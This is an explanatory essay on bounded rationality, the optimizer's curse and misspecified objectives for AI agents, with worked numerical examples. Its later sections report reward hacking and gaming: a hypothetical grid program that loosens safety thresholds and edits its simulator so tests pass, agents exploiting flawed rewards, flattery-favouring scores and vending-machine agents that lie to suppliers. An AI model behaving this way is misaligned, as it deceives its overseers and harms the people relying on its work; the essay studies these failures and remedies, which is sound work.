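Many practical problems belong to a group called NP-complete. A proposed answer to one of these problems is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. Most experts think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists in which 88% of respondents held this view.

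Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2015), in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation*, proved that the textbook consumer's problem is NP-complete when goods come in whole units. Their consumer knows every price, has a fixed income and a utility function written as a formula, and must find out whether any affordable basket reaches a given level of utility. Finding a nearly optimal basket is also hard. *The complexity of choice and loss aversion* gives a similar result for a satisficing consumer, though a satisficer can lower its standard if the search takes too long.

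In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, John spends slightly over $3 every morning on a coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but thinks he can't afford a car. Mary points out that a small car costs $99 a month, about what he spends on coffee and newspapers. John already knew both prices but had never compared the two options. He gives up the coffee and buys the car. A perfect maximiser would not change its mind on hearing something it already knew.

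Gilboa and colleagues suggest that households cope by dividing their income among categories such as food and transport, partly by copying similar households. This can lead to mental accounting, in which people treat money as if it came from separate pots. Someone might buy a scarf as a birthday present but refuse to buy the same scarf on an ordinary day. A program that budgeted by category would tend to miss trades between categories, such as John giving up coffee to buy a car.

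One reply to such results comes from *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2011), which showed that computational limits need not make any visible difference to consumer theory. If a record of someone's purchases fits any utility function at all, it also fits one that is easy to maximise. An economist who only observes purchases therefore never has to assume that shoppers solve intractable problems. But this reply doesn't help an explicit maximiser, because its owner has already chosen the objective. If the program used an easier objective that fits its past purchases, it might choose the wrong basket in future.

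### Equilibria that nobody can find

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one, provided that players can choose at random, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. His proof gives no quick way to find an equilibrium. Efficient methods exist for two-player games in which one side wins what the other loses, such as the solved form of poker, but in most economic dealings both sides can gain.

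*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game, even approximately, is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two players.

A typical PPAD problem is to find the end of a very long path. Imagine a building with 2<sup>60</sup> rooms, in which each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program that looks up the next room. A path that starts at a room with no way in must end somewhere, but walking to the end could take 10<sup>18</sup> steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every such building. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that PPAD problems are hard is a little weaker than the evidence that NP-complete problems are.

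They also conclude that if "your laptop can't find" an equilibrium, "then, probably, neither can the market." Agents that can't find an equilibrium have to guess what the others will do.

All these results concern the worst case, so they rule out a method that is fast and right every time, but not one that is fast and right on nearly every problem an agent meets. For example, the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games appears to be efficient in practice. The results also describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so they matter little for small ones.

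Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, imagines a program that solves 99% of its problems in a minute but needs a year for each of the others. An agent could stop the program after a minute and, if it had no answer, pick an acceptable option. Camara accepts that this may be sensible, but it isn't rational in the economist's sense, which requires the best choice every time. His point counts against the strict claim that software could be homo economicus. An owner would care more about how much the agent loses on the other 1% of choices, which the theorems don't quantify.

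### Treating connected decisions as separate

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In all, 73% of people chose the certain gain and the risky loss. The table compares that combination with the risky gain and the certain loss.

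| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss | +$240 | −$760 |
| Risky gain and certain loss | +$250 | −$750 |

The less popular combination is $10 better whatever happens. People missed this because they considered each choice separately, which economists call narrow bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Freeman, 2020) found that in three kinds of experiment, 40% to 43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, while at most 15% made choices consistent with weighing all the decisions together.

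Computational difficulty can't fully explain this, since two choices make only four combinations. But Camara proved that an agent with limited time may have no other way to stay consistent when it faces many decisions.

His model agent faces many choices at once. Each choice is from its own list of gambles, and different gambles may depend on the same event. He makes four assumptions.

1. The agent is rational, in the sense that its choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function.
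2. It is tractable, meaning that a computer could make all its choices in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the list of options.
3. It treats all sources of income alike, so $10 from one asset is as good as $10 from another.
4. There is no fast method for NP-complete problems.

It follows that the agent's utility function must be a sum of separate parts:

$$u(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \cdots + f(x_n)$$

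An agent with this utility function can make each choice as if the others did not exist, but requiring utility to be a sum of separate parts is a severe restriction. A cautious investor might want to maximise the square root of total income, which isn't such a sum. For incomes of $9 and $16, the square root of the total is 5, while the separate square roots add up to 7. If only total income matters, the formula works only when *f* is a straight line, so the agent must be indifferent to risk.

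The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a set of gambles. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to hire Ann and whether to hire Bob. Each of three colleagues has two wishes and is content if either comes true.

- Colleague 1 wants Ann in or Bob in.
- Colleague 2 wants Ann in or Bob out.
- Colleague 3 wants Ann out or Bob in.

Suppose a random draw now picks one colleague. "Hire Ann" becomes a gamble that pays $1 if the draw picks colleague 1 or 2, and "don't hire Ann" pays $1 if it picks colleague 3. "Hire Bob" pays $1 for colleague 1 or 3, and "don't hire Bob" pays $1 for colleague 2. An agent that wants the best chance of receiving at least $1 will hire both, which satisfies everyone.

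Nobody knows a method that always finds the best combination quickly when there are 60 candidates and a long list of colleagues. An agent that could always choose the best gambles quickly would provide such a method. Camara showed that a similar translation works for every utility function that treats income sources alike but isn't a sum of separate parts.

Without the third assumption, and with a stronger version of the fourth, the agent can let some choices depend on others, as long as there are not too many connections between them. For example, someone's need for sunscreen and winter coats depends on where they live. They can plan what to buy for each possible location and then choose where to live.

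### When breaking the rules pays

An agent can also give up consistency. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the agent has to make 98 choices before somebody draws one. The first choice is between $1 if ball 1 comes up and $1 if ball 99 or 100 comes up. The later choices replace ball 1 with ball 2, then ball 3, and so on up to ball 98. The agent's owner wants to maximize the expected square root of total winnings.

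A narrow agent takes balls 99 and 100 every time, because two balls are better than one. It has a 2% chance of winning $98 and otherwise gets nothing, so its score is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

A "greedy" algorithm makes the choices in order, counting the gambles it has already accepted and treating all later ones as paying nothing. It begins with balls 99 and 100. Taking them again would add 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while ball 2 adds 0.01, so it takes ball 2 and then every ball up to 98. This gives it a 99% chance of winning $1 and a score of 0.99, the best possible here.

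Camara proved that the greedy algorithm achieves at least half of the best possible score if the objective never falls as winnings rise and has diminishing returns. But no continuous utility function would produce all of the algorithm's choices, so an economist would call it irrational. With an objective such as this square root, no agent both tractable and rational can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score as the number of choices grows. In a version with 10,000 balls, the narrow agent's score falls to 0.02.

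Limits on computation weaken the case for consistency. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money, as the money pump shows, but an agent with too little time to optimise may lose more by being consistent. A test that scores only consistency, like the one in which a GPT model divided up budgets, could therefore favour the worse agent. The danger is small when there are few choices, because a program with a dozen yes-or-no decisions can check all 4,096 combinations.

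### The optimizer's curse

Narrow bracketing concerns how an agent combines its choices. An agent that makes only one choice can still be too optimistic about it.

Picking the higher of two estimates can introduce a bias even when neither estimate is biased on its own. Suppose a program compares two equally good suppliers, and its estimate of each one's value is equally likely to be $10,000 too high or $10,000 too low, independently of the other. The program picks the supplier with the higher estimate. That estimate is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average the program overestimates the supplier's value by 0.75 × 10,000 − 0.25 × 10,000 = $5,000.

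James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their "true value" is what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, so the errors come from limited analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let μ be an option's true value and *V* an unbiased estimate of it. The program chooses option *c*, which has the highest estimate, while option *b* is truly the best. Then

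$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left-hand inequality holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *c*, and the right-hand one holds because *c* has the higher estimate. The last term averages zero because *b*'s estimate is unbiased. On average, the program therefore either overestimates the value of its chosen option or estimates it correctly.

The size of the error depends on the number of options. Suppose there are *n* options of equal value, whose estimates have independent errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all the errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, so its average is

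$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The table gives the result for different numbers of options.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the apparent best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If ten suppliers are each worth $100,000 a year and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $10,000, the one with the highest estimate will look worth about $115,400. An owner who saw the program switch suppliers every year, and each time get less than it had estimated, might call it greedy or overconfident.

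The optimizer's curse is worst when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three options with evenly spaced true values in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average overestimate is 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation. An error that all the options share, such as a wrong forecast of total demand, does not add to the curse because it doesn't affect which option looks best.

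*The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that an optimizer with this problem can still make good decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is the best choice. The program can choose badly when it compares that option with one whose value is well established. If the current supplier is reliably worth $110,000, switching to one that looks worth $115,400 but is really worth $100,000 loses $10,000 a year.

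The program also tends to pick options it knows little about, because their estimates have the largest errors. Learning agents subject to the hot stove effect instead avoid variable options, because they correct lucky estimates but not unlucky ones. A program that chooses only once has no chance to correct a lucky estimate.

Q-learning, the method behind the pricing agents, has a version of the curse. Each update uses the highest estimate in the next row of the table, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is too high on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer (2019)*, a blog post on the mathematics, describes a remedy by the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt. The agent keeps two tables and uses one to pick the best action and the other to value it. Because the tables learn from different data, an overestimate in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

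### Correcting the curse

The correction that Smith and Winkler recommend is to move each estimate towards what the program would have expected before the analysis. Suppose suppliers' true values follow a normal distribution with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of τ, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value of a supplier with estimate *V* is

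$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If *m* is $100,000, τ is $5,000 and σ is $10,000, the fraction is 25/125, or one fifth. The highest of ten estimates will average about $117,200. Shrinkage reduces this to $103,400, which is what the chosen supplier is worth on average.

Shrinkage can also change which supplier the program should choose. Supplier A's estimate is $112,000 with a σ of $10,000, and supplier B's is $108,000 with a σ of $2,500. A's estimate shrinks to $102,400. B's fraction is four fifths, so its estimate shrinks only to $106,400, and the program should choose B.

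The correction works only if the program has roughly the right values of *m*, τ and σ, and Ben-Haim asks where those values are supposed to come from. If the program uses $20,000 for τ, which is too high, it reduces the $117,200 only to about $113,800, which is still more than $10,000 too optimistic. If its value for τ is too low, it may reject a supplier that really is excellent.

A program can estimate τ from how widely its estimates vary, since their variance should be τ² + σ². Ten suppliers are too few to do this well. In the example, τ² is 25 million, but an estimate of it based on ten suppliers would typically be off by about 59 million, even if σ were known exactly. A firm that makes thousands of similar decisions can estimate τ much more accurately. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) tested a correction of this kind at Meta, on experiments selected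 because their results looked good. The correction reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

More computing power does not remove the curse if the program uses it only to search more widely. Suppose the program considers 1,000 suppliers instead of ten, with τ and σ as before. The supplier it chooses is now worth about $107,200 on average instead of $103,400, so the wider search helps. But the uncorrected estimate of that supplier's value rises from $117,200 to $136,200, and the gap between the estimate and the actual value roughly doubles. Using the extra power to improve the estimates would reduce the gap.

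### Are human biases good shortcuts?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that many human biases come from using limited mental resources well. Their approach, resource-rational analysis, applies bounded optimality to the brain. They look for the mental strategy with the best average results after accounting for the mental resources it uses.

One of their examples is anchoring, the tendency of guesses to stay too close to a starting number. Someone who wants to know when George Washington became president might start from 1776 and adjust upwards. If each adjustment takes effort and improves the guess by less than the last, it makes sense to stop before reaching the answer, so the guess will usually be too early. In experiments that Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues published in 2018, people adjusted their guesses less when slowness was heavily penalized and more when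 errors were.

Another example is the weight people give to rare disasters. Suppose a $50 policy insures a homeowner against a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Her expected loss is $100, so she should buy the policy. If she imagines five possible years, drawn according to the real odds, there is a 95% chance that none includes the disaster, and she will see no reason to buy. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu showed that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes should think of extreme ones more often than they occur. This improves decisions but leaves the person overestimating how common such events are, much like the people prospect theory describes, who buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

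Almost any bias can look sensible if the theorist waits until the results are in to choose the penalty for thinking longer. The anchoring experiments are good evidence because the researchers varied the penalties and predicted the results. The 73% who gave up $10 for certain in Tversky and Kahneman's problem are much harder to defend, because adding up the four combinations takes a minute. They may have been following a habit that works well when there are hundreds of decisions, but that explanation would need its own test.

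If Lieder and Griffiths are right, machines with different limits should have different biases. Griffiths argued in 2020 that human intelligence takes the form it does because people have short lives, one brain each and slow ways of sharing what they know. A program can run on more processors or copy its data to another machine. One that simulates 1,000 possible years has only about a one in 23,000 chance of missing the homeowner's disaster, so it would gain little by exaggerating rare events as people do.

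The optimizer's curse can be worse for machines. A person who compares three equally good suppliers overestimates the winner by 0.85 standard deviations on average, while a program that compares 1,000 with equally rough estimates overestimates it by 3.24. The program's owner can reduce this bias by recording the program's estimate for each supplier it chose and what that supplier delivered. After enough purchases, the owner can use the record to work out how far to shrink the next estimate.

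## What if the agent is given the wrong objective?

In April 2011 a bookseller on Amazon asked $23,698,655.93 for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. A few weeks earlier, used copies were listed from $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, traced the price to two pricing programs. Only two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were selling new copies. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

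Each round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). The recorded prices fit these multipliers closely. When Eisen's lab first looked, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. With these multipliers, bordeebook's price two rounds later should have been about $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring it to $23.7 million.

Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and needed a markup because it planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Either rule is sensible if the other seller's price doesn't change. Together they raise prices whenever bordeebook's markup is more than about 0.17%, and neither program had an upper limit. On 19 April, presumably after somebody noticed, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97.

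These programs followed fixed rules exactly and did not search for the best price. The rules left out something both owners wanted, a price that somebody might pay. The damage was probably no worse than a lost sale. The same kind of omission can do more harm in a program explicitly designed to maximise a score, because a program that is better at raising its score can sacrifice more of whatever the score leaves out.

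### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

Employers faced this problem long before programmers did. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that reward something other than what they want. Universities, for example, want good teaching but promote people for their research.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying for results can backfire when a job has several parts. Suppose a teacher divides her time between drilling pupils for a test and encouraging their curiosity, and the school can measure only test scores. A bonus for test scores gives her a reason to drill more and spend less time encouraging curiosity. If curiosity matters enough, the school does better to pay a fixed salary without a bonus.

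This works because many teachers will do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus. A program that explicitly maximises its reward has no such habit. Halving its reward for test scores doesn't change what it does, because the action that earned the most before still earns the most. Removing the reward altogether leaves the program indifferent between teaching and doing nothing.

### An objective with something missing

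Suppose a company has 100 units of effort to split between profit and service, and the owner values the result at

$$V = \ln(\text{profit}) + \ln(\text{service})$$

The best split is 50 units on profit and 50 on service. The company starts with 20 on profit and 80 on service, and the owner installs a program whose objective counts only profit.

| Profit (the program's score) | Service | True value to the owner |
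|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

At first the program helps, because the company was neglecting profit. Beyond 50 units, every further gain in its score leaves the owner worse off. Each time service falls to a tenth of its previous level, the owner loses about 2.3, while the profit term can never exceed ln(100), or about 4.6, so true value falls without limit as service approaches zero. An imprecise program that stops 20 units short of the maximum leaves the owner no worse off than before, but a program with the same objective that gets within 0.0001 of the maximum does great damage.

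If service collapsed at a real company, customers would leave and profit would fall. The example applies better to things the owner values that never add to profit, or that add to it too late for the program to count.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The machine's objective mentions only some of them, and the machine keeps pushing its score towards the highest attainable level. Name any level of true value, however low. The machine will eventually bring the person down to it or below it if three conditions hold:

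1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set.)
2. At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough.
3. Nobody changes the objective.

The proof starts from the state with the highest machine score among all feasible states worth at least some level *u* to the person. From there, the machine can raise its score by taking a little from an attribute that its objective omits and giving it to one that the objective counts. No state worth *u* or more has a higher score than the starting state, so the new state must be worth less than *u*.

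The first condition holds, under some technical assumptions, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. That is true of most things people want. The second condition is more restrictive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content, whose true value is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100.

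Suppose the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of the other two attributes, for a total of 16, and its program counts only revenue and engagement. As the program shifts resources toward those two, the total rises to 20, with 5 of each attribute, and then falls to 14.1, with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the others. If no attribute can go below zero, the loss stops there, and the site ends up worse off than it began, but not catastrophically.

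The theorem also shows only the eventual result of optimising a fixed objective forever, not how long that result takes to arrive. An owner who stops the program early may gain overall.

### Capable agents and flawed scores

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable learning agents do more harm. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses and an Atari game. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks and, in some cases, how long the agents trained, how precisely they could act or how good their information was.

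In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose nine cars travel at 60 miles an hour if the tenth stays on the ramp, and all ten travel at 50 if it merges. The average speed is 50 if the car merges and (9 × 60 + 0) / 10 = 54 if it stays, so the agent scores higher by staying, although its passengers never reach their destination.

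The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and results from smaller agents had shown little sign of the drop. In another traffic test, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left its score about the same but reduced the true reward.

In one of the other four cases, an Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so the wrong objective did little harm. Greater skill helps as long as, among the behaviours the agent can find, the same ones score best on both the flawed objective and the true one.

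That agreement can be misleading, because a score that works well for ordinary options can still be a terrible guide to the highest-scoring one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a language model. The score is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as a flattering tone.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant part | Score |
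|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The better of the two common answers has the higher score. But a maximiser always picks C, the worst of the three, and gets a quality of 0.4. Leaving the model alone would give an average quality of 0.74.

Rewarding progress towards a goal can cause a different problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can stop an agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose a sales program gets 100 points for each sale and, as encouragement, 5 points for every day it has an interested customer. After each sale, the next takes 50 days to complete. Selling earns an average of about 2 points a day, while keeping one customer interested forever earns 5, so the program never sells anything.

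*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent program would do little harm, because it would struggle to get its software changes accepted.

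An engineer can forbid any one of these tricks after finding it. Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable agent has too many others for anyone to list in advance. They put a lower limit on the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

Here *V* is the lowest acceptable value, *v* is slightly above the average value of optimising an arbitrary objective, and *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits.

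That is only half a gigabyte. The limit becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rarer, and Marklund and colleagues suppose they are, saying that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of equally good outcomes, but an agent still can't generalise from one group to another, which people do constantly. The theorem explains how competence could turn a small omission into a disaster, but it is weak evidence that any actual objective would do so.

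### Different objectives for limited agents

The best objective for an agent with limited computing power can differ from its owner's wishes, although the discussion so far has treated an exact match as best. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separated the designer's goal from the agent's internal reward and asked whether the two should always be the same.

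The agent was a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid, where each row was a dead-end corridor. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to see how to reach the worm. A bird that could plan only three steps ahead often saw no reward and moved at random.

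The researchers gave the bird an extra reward for actions it had not tried recently:

$$R = \beta_E \times (\text{just ate}) + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Something it did on the previous step earns nothing extra, and something it did 50 steps ago earns nearly the full bonus. The bonus sends the bird through the corridors systematically, even when it can't see a worm within its planning range.

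Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights β at each planning depth from zero to nine steps. With no planning, the reward made no difference because the bird acted at random. With eight steps or more, the designers' own reward was the best. At depths in between, the altered reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only on reaching it and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. The table shows the results as worms eaten in 200,000 steps.

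| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Designers' own reward | about 2 |
| Random movement | about 1,200 |
| Best altered reward | about 14,900 |
| Agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | about 23,100 |

The bird with exactly the right objective did far worse than one that wandered at random. The best altered reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147, which would be hard to guess from the designers' goal.

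The example of a shop shows how this connects the limits on computation with the danger of a wrong objective. Suppose the shop's program plans one week ahead, and a customer who gets a refund will bring in $60 of profit next month. The program's plan includes only the cost of the refund, so it refuses a $20 refund that would leave the owner $40 better off. If the owner adds a bonus worth $30 to the program's objective for each satisfied customer, the program pays the $20 refund but still refuses one of $80, as it should.

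Now the owner upgrades to a program that plans a year ahead, but leaves the bonus in place. This program counts both the bonus and next month's $60, so an $80 refund looks $10 better than refusing, when it actually loses $20. The bonus corrected the old program's short-sightedness, but the new program already counts future income, so the bonus makes it overvalue refunds. An owner therefore has to revise the objective when the agent improves, even if the owner's wishes haven't changed.

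Finding a good substitute objective also takes a lot of trial and error. Sorg and colleagues ran their agents in the simulation repeatedly with different weights and counted the worms. A business would need an equally good simulation and a way to measure what it really wants.

### Asking the owner

One remedy is to make the program uncertain about its objective, so that it is sometimes worth asking its owner before acting. Suppose a purchasing program estimates a 90% chance that its owner would gain $10,000 from a new supplier, and a 10% chance that she would lose $50,000 because she cares about something the program has no information about. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 50,000 = $4,000 on average. Asking first costs $500 of her time, but she will veto a bad deal, so it is worth 0.9 × 10,000 − 500 = $8,500. A program that was certain it should maximise savings would go ahead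 without asking.

The program still has to learn what she wants, and it may learn badly. Naudé cites a study by Kuriksha of agents that had to decide how much to save. Agents that learned to save well when they were poor saved badly when the researcher made them rich, and vice versa. Naudé also repeats Turchin and Denkenberger's warning that a machine that learned human values from popular television might learn them from *Game of Thrones*.

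*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a related training method that gives less weight to the measured reward in situations where it is likely to be wrong. This can help only as far as the agent can recognise those situations. Bordeebook's rule, for example, had no check to flag a price of $3 million as suspicious.

The owner can also correct the objective as the program works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can keep true value rising if the owner always rewards the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the company with 100 units, profit matters more at first, so the owner rewards profit until it passes 50 units, then rewards service instead. If the program moves five units between checks, true value will stay above 7.8 once it reaches that level.

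The faster the program acts, the more often the owner has to check it. If it moves 60 units between checks, it will go from 20 units of profit to 80, and she will have gained nothing. If it moves 79 units, true value will fall to 4.6 before she checks. With weekly checks, the book prices would still have grown about fivefold between one check and the next.

The proof also assumes that the program never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the program could cut service drastically for a tiny increase in profit before the first check, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. The owner also has to see the real results. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) warns about language-model agents that judge for themselves whether they have finished a task. Their favourable verdict is one more score to maximise, and it can keep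 improving while the work makes no progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to forbid the program to change anything its objective omits. The program then can't harm service, but it also can't take resources from service when the company provides too much of it. The designer would have to list everything the program must leave alone, and if she could do that, she could probably have written a better objective.

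### Limiting the search

A program can also search less thoroughly. A satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, but that option may be harmful. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's more careful version, the quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the program's objective and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best.

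If *D*(*a*) is the probability of an action in the ordinary distribution and *q* is the fraction the program picks from, then the probability that it chooses the action is

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose one in 10,000 of the trades a person might make would cause a $1 million loss that the program's objective doesn't count. The person's expected loss is $100 per trade. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of those trades is at most ten times as likely to make the disastrous one, so its expected loss is at most $1,000. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is $10,000. If the disastrous trade has the highest score, a maximiser will make it every time and lose $1 million.

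The method works well on the language model's three answers. A quantilizer that picks from the top 51% chooses C only 4% of the time and A otherwise, so its average quality is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the unmodified model and 0.4 for the maximiser. The average falls to 0.80 if it picks from the top 10%, and to 0.4 if it picks from the top 2%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds only if the ordinary actions are reasonably good by the designer's standards and there is a limit to how far the objective can underrate an action. Without that limit, only simply imitating people has a guarantee. Carey also tried the method on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, a learning agent that maximised the flawed reward exploited it. The car, for example, was rewarded for being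 far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.

Quantilizers beat the maximisers every time. They clearly beat imitation only in the robot task, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. An owner who already has good human examples may gain little from a quantilizer.

The protection also weakens when the program makes many decisions. If it picks from the top 10% ten times, a particular disastrous series of choices can become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely. The method also depends on the honesty of the behaviour it starts from. If a tenth of shopkeepers lie to their suppliers and those lies are the most profitable actions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will always lie, as some of the vending-machine agents did.

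Marklund and colleagues call the general principle Goldilocks' Law. They proved that, under mild conditions, some objective with little information about the designer's wishes can do better than an untrained agent if the designer limits the optimisation by the right amount. The designer can't learn the right amount from the theorem, and setting the limit too tightly loses much of what the agent could have achieved. If the objective was already correct, the limit reduces performance for no benefit.

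### Small worlds

Naudé thinks the problem is less urgent for narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task. He draws on Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where an agent can always consider the possible results before acting, and large worlds, where it can deal with some problems only as they arise. Expected utility theory works in small worlds because the agent can look ahead in this way. Naudé argued in 2023 that existing AI systems, including chatbots and search engines, worked only in small worlds. He would therefore call their risks safety problems rather than alignment problems, the usual term for cases where AI systems fail to share human goals.

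The biology book example supports his view. A line of code that refused any price above $200 would have prevented the $23 million price, with no need for a theory of human values. Engineers have long used similar limits on boilers and lifts.

But an agent that operates in a small world can have large effects, as the mutual fund's selling program did in the 2010 flash crash. Naudé's label, "safety problem", fits that case too because the remedies were ordinary engineering, but a safety problem can still be a large one.

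His argument is weaker for the language-model agents that have appeared since. The Q-learning pricing agents faced only 225 possible pairs of past prices, so an inspector could check their response to every one. Nobody can list every situation that might face an agent that writes its own emails to suppliers.

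## Do agents built on language models inherit human biases?

A language-model agent's attitude to risk comes from training rather than from rules written into its code, and people wrote most of the training text. Suppose that text includes 1,000 stories in which someone is offered a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, and the person declines in 700 of them. A model that predicts text accurately will continue a new story like these with a refusal about 70% of the time, even though it has no stake in the money.

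Later training can strengthen such habits, because the human raters who guide it may prefer answers that reflect their caution. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares a trained model to a method actor. Developers specify how the assistant should behave but can't cover every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour.

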